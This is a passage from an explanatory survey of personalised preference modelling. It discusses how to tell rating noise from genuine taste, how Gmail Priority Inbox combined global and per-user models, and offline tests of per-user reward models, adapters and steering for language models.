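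Consistent halves could still result from what people ask about rather than how they judge answers. A programmer mostly compares models on code and a novelist mostly on prose, so their rankings could differ even if they would judge any given pair of answers alike. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 votes that the same site collected in 2025 and found that model rankings changed with the topic. They also found more than 1,000 prompts that were only greetings, such as "hi there". The answers to these often barely differed, but voters picked a winner 79 per cent of the time, compared with 72.5 per cent across the whole dataset. Many of those choices were probably arbitrary.

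Gârbacea and colleagues found that using topics and writing style to predict a user's Elo scores gave an error 35 per cent lower than predicting the average for everyone. But they chose their model's design by its performance on the same 18 users for whom they report this result, so the true gain is probably smaller.

### Telling taste from noise

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a useful way to separate the possible causes of disagreement. It divides the variation in people's labels into four parts:

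- the item itself, such as a message that everyone finds hard to classify
- a person's general tendency, as when Tomas calls more mail junk than Ruth does
- a particular person's response to a particular item, as when Tomas wants the newsletter and Ruth doesn't
- the occasion, as when Ruth clicks in a hurry

A personal threshold can account for a person's general tendency to judge more strictly or leniently than others. A personal ranking is worthwhile only if people respond differently to particular items. A single judgement cannot distinguish such a response from chance variation, so the same person has to judge the same item at least twice.

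Let p be the probability that a person picks answer A over answer B on a given occasion. If judgements are independent and tastes stay the same, then

agreement with oneself − agreement with another person = 2 × Var(p)

where Var(p) is the variance of p between people. If everyone picks A 80 per cent of the time, two judgements agree 68 per cent of the time, whether they come from one person or two. Nearly a third of the pairs of judgements conflict even though nobody's taste differs. If half the people pick A 80 per cent of the time and the other half 20 per cent, agreement with oneself is still 68 per cent, but agreement with a randomly chosen other person falls to 50 per cent. That gap of 18 points is the evidence of taste.

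People's real consistency may be about that low. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had 87 people compare answers to questions from their own chat histories. Ten repeated 75 judgements three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68 per cent of the time (74 per cent for strong preferences and 59 per cent for slight ones). With so few repeats, the overall figure could easily be ten points off. Still, two people with identical tastes and this level of consistency would disagree on roughly a third of the pairs.

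PRISM, a 2024 dataset used in many studies of personalisation, made it possible to follow individuals. It contains 68,371 ratings by 1,500 people from 75 countries, but participants wrote their own prompts, so hardly anyone judged the same item as anyone else. Some people happened to rate the same exchange more than once. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that one person had given the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Among 683 pairs of near-identical items, each pair rated by one person, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale in 20 per cent of cases. A contrast effect may explain part of this, since participants saw up to four opening replies together and an ordinary greeting looks better beside a bad one.

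Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some ratings express no preference, while others are judgements people construct on the spot from whatever comes to mind. They suggest checking whether answers stay the same over time and across different wordings, presentation orders and items that involve the same value. These checks cannot detect people who consistently understand the question differently from one another. One user might take "important" to mean urgent, and another interesting. This is a serious problem when ratings are pooled into an average, but less so for a personal inbox, where the model can learn what each user means.

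Discarding inconsistent raters can skew the results. In a second dataset, about harmful requests, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Some of the link between consistency and higher scores may come from the scale itself, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary.

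People can judge the same models inconsistently even within a single session. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants about two years later to talk to four models without knowing which was which. Participants rated each conversation and also ranked the models. The model whose conversation they rated highest also came first in their ranking only 68.8 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance.

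Of the four models, the personal model had learned a short numerical code for each person from their old PRISM ratings, while the pooled model had learned from everyone's ratings together. Participants chose the personal model's opening answer in 31.8 per cent of trials and the pooled model's in 28.5 per cent. After longer conversations, they rated the personal model 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale, but the difference in how often each model came first was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on a diverse group of people. This could mean that people's tastes overlap a great deal, or that PRISM has too little data on each person, since the median participant contributed only 19 comparisons.

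The Community Alignment dataset provides more data per person and far more overlap between people. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in five countries, with a median of 67 each. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. In an earlier survey of 15,000 people, the researchers had found that the usual answers of 21 models matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences on two broad dimensions of values. Because choosing between four answers that express the same values reveals little about taste, they asked a model to write several contrasting answers at once. The overlap makes it possible to measure how much people agree with each other, but without planned repeats, the dataset cannot be used to measure how much each person agrees with themselves.

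*RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026) compares different people's choices and the same person's repeated choices in one dataset. Ten people chose what they would want a robot to do in the same 1,800 scenes, and 20 of the scenes came up twice without warning. The researchers use the repeats to estimate each person's consistency and do not treat differences between people as errors. However, they measure the two on different scales, so one figure cannot be subtracted from the other. Consistency is the share of yes-or-no decisions that stayed the same when a scene was repeated. People selected on average 2.24 of the five actions in a scene, so random selection at that rate would already score about 50 per cent. Agreement between people is the overlap between their sets of chosen actions. The researchers also picked the ten participants from a group of twenty because their questionnaire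 answers differed most, which probably exaggerates the variety of tastes.

Hotmail's system could have supplied the missing comparison for email. It already asked many people about the same mailing, and would only have needed to ask some of them about it again a few weeks later.

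## Production data from Gmail's Priority Inbox

Recipients of Hotmail's gray mail disagreed about whether they wanted a message at all. Google tried to make a finer distinction with Priority Inbox, a Gmail feature that picks out the important messages from mail that has already passed the spam filter. *Email overload?* (Aberdeen, 2010) announced the feature on 30 August 2010. Priority Inbox split the inbox into "Important and unread", "Starred" and "Everything else", and gave users two buttons for marking a conversation as important or not important. A wrongly demoted message stayed in the inbox, where the user had a fair chance of noticing it.

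Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater explained the method in *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox*, a workshop paper from the same year. They borrowed ideas from Gmail's spam filter but found importance harder to predict, because users disagree about what is important.

### How the system defines importance

The engineers wanted the feature to work for people who never press either button, so they defined importance by behaviour. A message's importance is the probability p that the user will act on it within a set time after delivery, given a chance to see it. Opening the message, replying to it and marking it as important all count as acting. The time window runs from T_min, which is less than a day and gives the user time to react, to T_max, which is a matter of days and limits how long Google has to store data about the message. The system then compares its prediction with what happened:

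- e = 1 − p if the user acted within the window
- e = −p if the user had a chance to see the message and did not act
- e = 0 if the user had no chance to see it, or acted outside the window

The system learns nothing from a message when the error is zero. Taken literally, the last rule discards replies that arrive sooner than T_min, which are probably the most urgent. The engineers' explanation suggests that they meant T_min only as a waiting period before the system treats a message as ignored.

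The upper limit, T_max, misses replies that people put off for too long. *Characterizing and Predicting Email Deferral Behavior* (2019) summarises research by Dabbish and Kraut, who found that people put off answering 37 per cent of the messages that need a reply. If Ruth leaves Monday's invoice until Friday and T_max is three days, the system either learns nothing from the invoice or counts it as ignored.

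The system also has to infer whether she had a chance to see the message, based on when she was last active in Gmail. A message far down the list can therefore count as seen even if she never scrolled to it.

The predictions rest on several hundred features of four kinds:

- Social features measure contact between sender and recipient, such as the share of the sender's mail that the recipient reads.
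- Content features pick out headers and recent words that go with the recipient acting, or not acting, on a message.
- Thread features record what the user has done in the conversation so far, for example whether they started it.
- Label features use the labels that the user's own filters attach to mail.

Many of these features already differ between users. If Ruth reads 90 per cent of a supplier's mail and Tomas reads 5 per cent, the same invoice has different features in their inboxes, so a model with the same weights for everyone can still rank it differently for each of them.

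### Adding a personal model to a global one

Google had plenty of data for a global model and very little for any one user. The engineers therefore added two scores together:

s = Σ f_i g_i + Σ f_i w_i

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

f_i is the value of feature i, g_i is its weight in the global model, and w_i is the user's own adjustment to that weight. The second sum also includes features that exist only in the personal model. The curve that turns the score into a probability is the same one the Bradley–Terry model applies to a difference between scores.

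Suppose the global weight for mail from a mailing list is −1.0 and Tomas's adjustment is +1.6. His total weight is 0.6, so being from a mailing list raises a message's score for him and lowers it for most other people. A new user's adjustments are all zero, so the global model serves them until there is evidence about them. If Google later changes the global weight to −1.2, Tomas's total falls to 0.4 without any retraining of his model.

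This is the theorists' formula of shared features and personal weights, with each user's weights written as g + w. Google's engineers chose the features by hand, so the system only had to learn the weights. This design also kept the computation needed for personalisation low. One processor core could update 35 users per second, so 80 cores could update ten million users in about an hour.

### How one message changes the weights

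After each message, the system adjusts the recipient's weights by the rule

w_i ← w_i + f_i × sgn(e) × max(|e| − ε, 0) / (‖f‖² + 1/(2C))

The term sgn(e) is +1 if the user acted and −1 if not. The tolerance ε makes the system ignore small errors. ‖f‖² is the sum of the squared feature values, which equals the number of active features when every value is 0 or 1. C sets how strongly the system reacts.

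The rule comes from *Online Passive-Aggressive Algorithms* (Crammer, Dekel and colleagues, 2006). Their basic method makes the smallest change to the weights that fully corrects the latest error, so one wrong label can move the weights a long way in the wrong direction. To handle unreliable labels, they proposed a gentler version that minimises half the squared change in the weights plus C times the square of the remaining error. This adds the term 1/(2C) to the rule's denominator. A large C makes the term negligible and gives nearly the full correction, while a small C gives a smaller one.

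Suppose a message for Ruth has three active features and a score of −1.0, so the predicted probability that she will act on it is 0.27. She opens it. The error is 0.73, or 0.63 after subtracting a tolerance of 0.1. If C is 0.5, the denominator is 3 + 1 = 4, and each of the three weights rises by 0.16. If she marks the message as important instead, that is better evidence, so the system can use a higher C, such as 5. The denominator is then 3.1, and each weight rises by 0.20.

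| What Ruth does | C | Change in score | New score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the message | 0.5 | +0.47 | −0.53 | 0.37 |
| Marks it as important | 5 | +0.61 | −0.39 | 0.40 |
| Leaves it alone | 0.5 | −0.13 | −1.13 | 0.24 |

At these settings, the probability for such messages rises above one half only after three opens or two manual corrections. No value of C would make a single correction enough. Crammer and colleagues designed the rule for cases where the error and the score are on the same scale, but Gmail's error is a probability and its score is a log-odds. A change in the log-odds changes the probability by at most a quarter as much, so one update can remove only about a quarter of the error.

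The effect of C also depends on the number of active features. With 100 of them, an update would move the score by 99.0 per cent of the full correction at C = 0.5 and 99.9 per cent at C = 5, so the higher value would give manual corrections almost no extra influence. Google would have needed far smaller values of C to give them noticeably more. Aberdeen and colleagues do not give the values they used, but they report using a higher C for manual corrections, a higher C for personal models than for the global one, and the highest C for new users.

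In *A Priority Inbox update*, Takacsi-Nagy (December 2010) acknowledged complaints that the feature learned too slowly and announced that Google had made it much more responsive to manual corrections. Gmail also began showing a short reason for each importance marker, such as the people in the conversation.

### Why users had to set their own thresholds

Google gave each user a personal threshold for marking mail as important. Aberdeen and colleagues reported a "huge variation" in how much important mail users wanted and could not relate it to what users did with their mail, so behaviour alone was not enough to set the threshold.

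Opening a message is a poor sign of importance because people open a lot of mail that merely interests them. Suppose Ruth and Tomas each open 40 of every 100 messages. Ruth wants only the ten that need action marked as important, while Tomas is happy to have all 40 marked. A system that learns from opens will mark the same number for both and annoy Ruth. Users also disagreed about whether a missed message was worse than a false alarm, as with the cost ratio λ for spam.

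Google moved a user's threshold when they marked several messages as important or several as unimportant. Lowering the threshold has the same effect as adding a constant to every score. The personal model could have learned that constant, but mainly from which messages the user opened, so it would have reflected how much mail they read rather than how much they considered important. Moving the threshold took effect immediately, whereas Google updated the weights only in the next round of batch processing. It also affected messages that had nothing in common with the ones the user had marked.

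Google has kept opens as a signal. In *Importance markers in Gmail*, a help page still online in 2026, it lists them alongside replies, stars, archiving and deleting, and invites users to correct wrong markers. Meanwhile, the company is rolling out an AI Inbox that summarises mail and detects tasks, according to GadgetBond's *Google rolls out AI Inbox and Gmail Live to paid users* (2026).

### Errors on the mail that users marked

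Aberdeen and colleagues compared three versions of the system on 160,000 messages that users had marked by hand. The global model alone got 45 per cent of them wrong. Adding personal models reduced the error rate to 38 per cent, and adding personal thresholds as well reduced it to 31 per cent.

The threshold, a single number per user, therefore removed as many errors as all the personal weights did. It might have removed more without the personal weights, but the comparison did not include the global model with personal thresholds, the combination Chang and colleagues tested on Hotmail's spam. The figure of 45 per cent also does not show how a completely impersonal system would perform, because the global model already used features such as how much of a sender's mail the recipient reads.

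Users mark messages mostly when the system has made a mistake, as Aberdeen and colleagues acknowledge, so error rates on marked messages are much higher than they would be on ordinary mail. This selection can also distort the comparison between versions. For example, two filters might each misjudge 100 of 1,000 messages but never the same ones. If users see filter A's results and mark only its mistakes, A will be wrong about every marked message and B about none, although they are equally accurate. The bias works against whichever version was running when users marked messages. The test therefore understates the full personal system's advantage if that system was running, and overstates it if a less personal version was.

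It is also unclear whether Google tested the system before or after it had learned from users' marks. If users had marked only mistakes made by the full personal system, its error rate on those messages would have been 100 per cent. The rate was 31 per cent, so either users marked some messages that the system had judged correctly, or they made their marks while a different version was running, or the system had already learned from the marks when Google scored it. In the last case, the test would favour personal models and thresholds, because both adjust to those marks. Aberdeen and colleagues do not mention setting any marked messages aside for testing.

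Aberdeen and colleagues also measured accuracy against users' behaviour, without manual marks, and got about 80 per cent, plus or minus five points. This is hard to judge without knowing how much mail users acted on. If they acted on a fifth of it, a system that called everything unimportant would also score 80 per cent. The false-negative rate was three to four times the false-positive rate, which they attributed to threshold adjustments. Assuming a ratio of 3.5 and the usual definitions of these rates, the system would have failed to mark as important 47 per cent of the messages users acted on if those made up a fifth of the mail, and 31 per cent if they made up half. Users probably would not have considered many of these to be mistakes, since people read mail that they themselves call unimportant.

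Accuracy was two or three points higher for people who actively used Priority Inbox. Aberdeen and colleagues attribute this to presentation bias, in which people are more likely to open the messages the system puts at the top, making some of its predictions come true.

### Time saved

Google also compared about 2,000 employees who used Priority Inbox with colleagues who received similar amounts of mail. The Priority Inbox users spent 6 per cent less time reading mail overall and 13 per cent less time reading unimportant mail. They were also more confident about archiving or deleting messages in bulk.

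Aberdeen and colleagues do not report assigning employees to the feature at random. Those who chose to try it may have been the ones already trying to spend less time on email, and matching people by mail volume does not remove that difference. The comparison is also weak evidence about personalisation, because it compared Priority Inbox with an ordinary inbox, not with a Priority Inbox that used only a global model. People would also spend less time reading if they were missing messages they needed, and Google did not measure whether they were.

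The company's public statements were less careful. Google's *Email overload?* (2010), an announcement for business customers, described the 6 per cent as time saved on email after people turned the feature on, which sounds like a before-and-after comparison. It then applied the figure to the 13 hours a week that office workers were said to spend on email, to get a saving of one work week a year. The arithmetic is right, but the workshop paper reports a saving only in reading time. If reading takes half of those 13 hours, the saving is about 20 hours a year. CNN Money's *Gmail's new mind-reading inbox* (2010) reported a test with more than 10,000 employees in which time spent in Gmail fell by 13 per cent. That figure may have been confused with the one for unimportant mail.

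By December, Takacsi-Nagy could compare Priority Inbox users with non-users across Gmail in general. Typical users of the feature spent 15 per cent less time reading email, but here too, people had chosen for themselves whether to use it.

### The same idea at Yahoo and LinkedIn

Before Google, Weinberger, Dasgupta and colleagues had added a global and a personal model together to filter spam at Yahoo, in *Feature Hashing for Large Scale Multitask Learning* (2009). They used 3.2 million messages from 433,167 users. Their model gave every word a global weight and a separate weight for each user, which made 16 trillion possible personal weights. To store them, they used a formula that assigns each combination of word and user to one of about four million slots, and they showed that accidental sharing of slots does little harm. They trained the model on ten days of mail and tested it on the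 next four. When both versions blocked 1 per cent of good mail, the personal version let through up to 30 per cent less spam than the global one, although the average user had supplied only about seven labelled messages. *Robust Online Multi-Task Learning with Correlative and Personalized Structures* (2017) also found, in a spam test with only four users, that shared and personal parts together did better than either alone.

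LinkedIn ran the kind of live experiment missing from Google's account. Ozcaglar, Geyik and colleagues (2019), in *Entity Personalized Talent Search Models with Tree Interaction Features*, ranked job candidates for recruiters by adding together a global score, a score for the individual recruiter and a score for the recruiter's contract. They trained the model on searches where LinkedIn had shuffled the candidates, so that candidates' positions in the results would not distort its estimates of recruiters' preferences. In a three-week test in 2018, the new ranking raised the rate at which candidates responded favourably to recruiters by 2.3 to 3 per cent, depending on how long the researchers waited for an answer. But the old ranking used a different type of model, so the personal scores may not have caused the improvement.

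Their offline results separate the two and are mixed. With a simple set of features, the global part of the new model made the top result 7.4 per cent more precise than the old ranking did, but adding the contract and recruiter scores cut the gain to 5.4 per cent. With features that combined a candidate's characteristics, the personal scores raised the gain from 4.8 to 8.5 per cent. The test covered only one day of searches, and Ozcaglar and colleagues give no margins of error. Still, the pattern fits the theory that the usefulness of personal weights is limited by the distinctions the shared features make.

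### IBM's prioritiser

In *EPIC*, Lu, Wen and colleagues (2011) at IBM built an email prioritiser that relied entirely on explicit feedback. They considered users' behaviour too unreliable, since people may read an important message in the preview pane without opening it, or answer it by phone. Eleven colleagues labelled 2,064 of their own messages as high or low priority and gave the sender, the subject or both as the reason.

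EPIC trained a complete classifier for each user and took a weighted average of the personal and global scores, whereas Gmail stored only each user's differences from the global model. The global classifier alone was the least accurate. It wrongly marked 23 per cent of low-priority messages as high priority, partly because participants' standards differed widely. One participant gave high priority to 27 per cent of messages, compared with an average of 55 per cent. The personal classifier was more accurate, and weighting the two equally gave 74.7 per cent accuracy.

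The best version reached 81.3 per cent accuracy. When a new message had the sender or subject that the user had given as the reason for an earlier verdict, EPIC copied that verdict. Otherwise, it combined the personal and global scores, giving the personal score four times the weight. The 6.6-point improvement is surprisingly large, since only about 10 per cent of test messages had a match. Copying verdicts for those messages could add that much only if the combined score had been wrong about at least two-thirds of them, but it was wrong about only around a quarter of all messages.

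Lu and colleagues also used the same messages to choose the best mixture and to report accuracy, and they split those messages at random instead of by date. EPIC could therefore learn from a later message in a conversation before judging an earlier one. EPIC's 81.3 per cent is not comparable with Gmail's 80 per cent, because EPIC had to match people's stated judgements, while Gmail had to predict their actions.

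How often a sender wrote to the user was the strongest predictor on average, but its weight varied widely between participants. How often the user wrote to the sender was a good predictor for nearly everyone. This difference helps to explain which weights need to be personal.

### Reading the user's history

Both systems stored a separate set of weights for each person. Mukherjee and Jiang (2019), in *A Content-Based Approach to Email Triage Action Prediction*, instead used one shared model that takes the user's recent mail as input for each prediction. They criticised Gmail's approach because a per-user model needs frequent retraining to keep up with changes in behaviour, whereas the history of recent mail is updated as messages arrive.

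Mukherjee and Jiang's data came from a defunct technology company and contained 429,084 messages to 268 people. Their model predicted whether a recipient would reply to the first message of a conversation by comparing it with up to ten recent messages that the person had answered and ten that they had not. They trained the model on eight months of mail and tested it on three months of later mail. They measured success by the chance that a message with a reply gets a higher score than one without, which is 50 per cent for random guessing.

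The best single model scored 77.7 per cent, compared with 71.3 per cent for a method that learned a fixed numerical code for each user. The model needed examples of unanswered mail as well as answered mail. With answered messages alone, it scored 72.5 per cent, less than the 76.2 per cent it scored with recent mail that wasn't marked as answered or unanswered. With only three answered and three unanswered messages, it scored 76.8 per cent, which is encouraging for new users with little mail history.

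The experiment did not include a per-user model of Gmail's type, so it does not show which approach is better. Mukherjee and Jiang also gave the model each recipient's overall reply rate and appear to have evaluated it on everyone's mail together. Some of its success may therefore come from knowing that one person answers more mail than another, which does not help rank the messages within either person's inbox. Replies are also a narrower sign of importance than opens. Recipients answered less than 10 per cent of the test messages, and Ruth's most urgent mail, such as an unpaid invoice or a notice that the school is closing early, may need no reply.

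## Offline experiments with per-user reward models and adapters

Gmail's engineers chose the features of a message by hand, and the system learned how much each user cared about them. Researchers who personalise language models usually let the system learn the features too, and many want to change what a model writes as well as how it ranks. Most of their tests are offline, using stored comparisons and texts with no user reacting. Personal models clearly beat shared ones in some of these tests and lose to them in others. Kang, whose theorem on user diversity assumes that people's preferences combine shared features with personal weights, describes the experimental evidence as mixed. Much of the disagreement between results comes from how researchers built the tests.

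### Fitting a new user's weights

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, and Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, both turn that formula into a working method:

1. Collect comparisons from many people and record who made each one.
2. Train a network that computes a few feature scores for any answer. At the same time, fit a list of weights for each person, so that the weighted scores predict everyone's choices as well as possible.
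3. Freeze the network. For a new user, collect a few comparisons and fit only that person's weights.

The last step is logistic regression with very few unknowns. Shenfeld and colleagues choose the weights λ that minimise

Σ_s ln(1 + e^(−λ·d_s)) + (c/2)‖λ‖²

Here d_s is the features of the option the user chose in comparison s minus the features of the one they rejected. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry penalty. The second, with strength c, stops the weights from growing without limit when a user's few answers are perfectly consistent.

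Suppose Nadia joins Ruth and Tomas's firm, and the network scores messages on market news and action needed. As before, the manager's thread scores (0, 1), the invoice (0, 0.5) and the newsletter (1, 0). Nadia makes three comparisons. Before the first one her weights are zero and every prediction is 50 per cent. Afterwards, the predictions depend on c:

| Nadia's choice | Difference in market news | Difference in action needed | Fitted probability, c = 0.1 | Fitted probability, c = 1 |
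|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter over thread | +1 | −1 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Thread over invoice | 0 | +0.5 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Newsletter over invoice | +1 | −0.5 | 0.89 | 0.68 |

With c = 0.1, the best weights are 2.34 for market news and 0.42 for action needed, which gives the order newsletter, thread, invoice. With c = 1, the best weights are 0.63 and −0.20, which puts the invoice above the thread, contrary to Nadia's choice. Both comparisons involving the newsletter lower the weight on action needed, and the stronger penalty restricts the weights so much that the best ones no longer satisfy the third comparison. When a user has answered only three questions, the designers' choice of c can determine the order of her mail.

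Shenfeld and colleagues choose the next comparison by finding the pair whose difference in scores is most uncertain, given the user's answers so far. In their tests, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. Nadia has mostly compared messages that have market news with messages that need action, so the system has learned little from her answers about messages with both features. The uncertainty (with c = 0.1) is 3.7 for a message with both features against one with neither, 2.1 for the newsletter against the thread, and 1.1 for the thread against the invoice. The system should therefore ask her to compare a message with both, such as a supplier's notice of a price rise that needs a reply, with a message that has neither. However, Shenfeld and colleagues' system generates both responses for each comparison, whereas an inbox assistant can only ask about mail that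 has arrived.

Bose and colleagues require each person's weights to be zero or more and to add up to one, instead of penalising large weights. A user who dislikes market news then cannot have a negative weight on a feature for it, so the shared network has to supply another feature that scores messages without market news higher.

### User vectors, adapters and steering

Variational Preference Learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues proposed in 2024, represents each user as a vector, or list of numbers. As Bose and colleagues describe it, one network computes this vector from the user's comparisons, and a shared reward model takes it as an extra input when scoring a response. During training, the method adds noise to the vectors so that the reward model also gives sensible scores for new users. A new user gets a vector at once, without any fitting, but extra answers may not improve it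 much. With simulated users, Shenfeld and colleagues measured 78 per cent for VPL after five answers and 80 per cent after both ten and twenty, while their own method scored 77, 83 and 85 per cent.

An adapter changes the language model itself. The usual design freezes a large matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving W + BA. Developers train only B and A on the user's data, store them, and load them when that user sends a request. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W has 16.8 million parameters. With rank 8, B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096, so the adapter has 65,536 parameters, or 0.4 per cent as many. Adapting 64 such matrices takes about 4.2 million parameters, which at 16 bits each occupy 8.4 MB per user, or 8.4 TB for a million users. Eight user weights at the same precision would take 16 bytes per user, or 16 MB for a million users.

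A single large disk can hold 8.4 TB, so storage alone need not rule adapters out. Training a million adapters and loading the right one for every request is harder. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) consider it infeasible to tune a model for each user by reinforcement learning at that scale. A few hundred emails are also little data for fitting four million parameters, and adapters tend to overfit when a user has little data, as Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*.

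Steering avoids training the language model at all. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, leave it frozen and adjust its choice of each token, which is a word or part of a word:

1. The frozen model proposes its most probable next tokens.
2. A personal reward model scores each of them, using shared features and the user's weights.
3. The system multiplies each token's probability by e^(score), rescales the results to add up to one, and picks a token.
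4. It repeats this until the answer is complete.

If the frozen model would begin a letter with "Dear" 60 per cent of the time and "Hi" 40 per cent, and the user's score for "Hi" is one point higher, the probability of "Hi" rises to 64 per cent. The calculation has the same form as the tuning formula for pooled training, but the system repeats it for each token and can use different weights for different users. This requires extra computation at every step and a reward model that can score unfinished sentences. Rezk and colleagues point out that a reward for a whole answer may not divide neatly among its tokens, which is a known source of error.

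### Gains with simulated users

Apart from one doubtful result on PRISM, the largest gain that Bose and colleagues report for new users comes from simulated users. They created 1,000 of these with very diverse tastes and gave the system nine comparisons from each. With personal weights, the system predicted 93.3 per cent of the users' other choices, against 86.4 per cent for a shared Bradley–Terry model. But each simulated user's taste was a weighted sum of ten existing reward models, the form their method assumes. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover such weights from very little data, but not that real people's tastes take this form.

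Shenfeld and colleagues had a language model play 84 users, each with two traits such as a liking for concise answers. They also needed many people's opinions of the same pair of answers, which PRISM does not contain, so they had a language model supply 50 opinions per pair. On this version of PRISM, answers steered by ten responses from a user beat ordinary answers 80.2 per cent of the time. Answers that followed instructions written by PRISM's real participants for themselves won 61.9 per cent of the time. A language model again judged the answers, so the result mainly measures how well the method satisfies a simulated participant.

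Their test with 28 volunteers is more convincing. Each volunteer compared 30 pairs of answers. The system learned from the first 15 pairs, and each of the remaining 15 paired GPT-4o's default answer with one the system had rewritten to suit the volunteer. Volunteers preferred the rewritten answer 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 57 to 77). However, some of the rewriting may have improved the answers for most people. Showing volunteers answers rewritten for somebody else would have revealed how much of the gain came from personalisation.

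In *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) worked on a far larger scale, with a dataset called AlignX that contains 1.3 million examples, about 93 per cent of them from the discussion site Reddit. A language model rated replies to the same post on 90 dimensions, from personality traits to interests. The researchers then took two replies with clearly different ratings, labelled one as preferred, and assembled a user profile to match that preference. The profile could contain 16 other replies with similar ratings, 16 pairs that expressed the same preference, or a written description of the user.

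The researchers discarded usernames and selected the replies in each profile for their similarity, so the replies may come from different people. The profiles therefore don't record the preferences of a million individuals. The test also didn't require anyone to choose between the two replies.

Li and colleagues trained one model to read the profile directly and another to work from a list of likes and dislikes that a language model had extracted from it. When the profile consisted of behaviour, the two models preferred the right reply 58 to 60 per cent of the time, while ordinary models scored about 50 per cent. When it was a written description, the two models reached 88 and 91 per cent. These higher figures are misleading, because a language model had written each description by comparing the two replies in the test. Giving the second model the correct list raised its overall score from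 71 to 91 per cent. Li and colleagues conclude that working out the preferences is the bottleneck, but the correct list was also derived from the two replies in the test.

Li and colleagues also reversed the preferences in the profiles to see whether the models' choices would reverse too. The model that used the extracted list reversed its choices 51 per cent of the time and the one that read profiles directly 37 per cent, compared with 3 to 8 per cent for ordinary models. Training on AlignX therefore made the models respond to the profile, though often not enough to change their choice. Training on more of this data did not always improve predictions of other people's choices. The direct model's accuracy on PRISM fell from 77 to 68 per cent when it was trained on all of the dataset instead of 7 per cent.

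### Real people with few comparisons

Bose and colleagues also tested their weights on people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. They trained the shared features on 20 people and fitted weights for 20 others from 50 comparisons each. With 100 comparisons from each person in the first group, the personal model predicted 66.2 per cent of the new people's choices and the shared model 60.0 per cent. With 150 comparisons each, the figures were 66.7 and 64.3 per cent, so the extra data cut the advantage of personalisation from 6.2 points to 2.4. A personal model can therefore look good partly because the shared model was trained on too little data.

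They reported 71 per cent on PRISM for the personal model and 61 per cent for the shared one, although new users had supplied fewer than four comparisons on average. Rezk and colleagues could not reproduce this result with the released code, and they attribute the failure to a problem in how the code prepares the data.

When Rezk and colleagues compared the methods on real PRISM choices, the shared reward model ranked 77.9 per cent of pairs correctly, and the best personal model, their adaptation of Shenfeld's, ranked 74.3 per cent. These figures rest on only one test comparison from each of 139 people, so the standard error of each is about 3.5 points. On all the held-out comparisons from new users, the shared model scored 64.5 per cent and the best personal model 62.7. The results are stronger evidence that personalisation did not help on PRISM than that it did harm.

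In a version of the Reddit summary data where users differed in a simple matter of style, the order was reversed, with Bose and colleagues' method ranking 82.6 per cent of pairs correctly and the shared model 73.7 per cent. This dataset has 100 comparisons for each new user, while PRISM has about 15, spread over whatever subjects people chose to discuss. If one in five of a person's choices goes against their lasting preferences, three of those 15 are misleading, and estimates of eight personal weights based on them will often be inaccurate. A shared model averages such errors over more than a thousand people. This suggests that personal weights are most useful when people differ in a few clear ways and each has answered many questions. They may suit triage better than open conversation, since the same senders and kinds of message recur.

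### Matching what the user wrote

Many experiments on personal writing give a model some of a person's old texts, ask it to write a new one, and compare the result with what the person wrote. This avoids asking the person for preferences. The usual measure is ROUGE, which counts the words the two texts share (ROUGE-1) or measures the length of the longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order (ROUGE-L).

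Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, used it to study a simple approach in which a model writes up to 30 candidates and a reward model picks one. If each candidate's true score has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and ρ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and the true ones, the expected score of the chosen text is roughly

μ + ρσ × c√(ln N)

where N is the number of candidates and c is a constant. For normally distributed scores, the best of 30 candidates is about two standard deviations above the average. A reward model with a correlation of 0.3 would gain about 0.6 of a standard deviation, and one with a negative correlation would do worse than picking at random.

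In writing titles for academic papers, a shared reward model did no better than random choice. It gave higher scores to worse titles for 46 per cent of the papers. If its positive and negative correlations with title quality were about equally strong, the average correlation would be only 8 per cent (54 − 46) of that strength.

On product reviews, separate reward models for each user did worse than the shared one, even though their average correlation with the true scores was slightly higher (0.43 against 0.40). For a quarter of the users, the personal model gave nearly the same score to everything, so its choices were close to random, a problem the shared model didn't have for any user.

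Zhang and He's remedy is to have each personal reward model predict a variance as well as a score. The training penalty for a prediction m, a predicted variance v and a true score y is

½ ln v + (y − m)² / (2v)

A large v shrinks the second term, so examples the model cannot fit have less influence on it. The first term keeps the model from assigning high uncertainty to every example. With 30 candidates, this version closed 51 to 84 per cent of the gap between random and perfect choice. With only five to ten, it beat a personal adapter on three of the five tasks.

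The experiment covered only the 20 or 30 users with the longest histories in each dataset. Personal models should perform best for these users, so their failure on product reviews is important evidence of their limits. The remedy's success is much weaker evidence of how well it would work for people who have written little.

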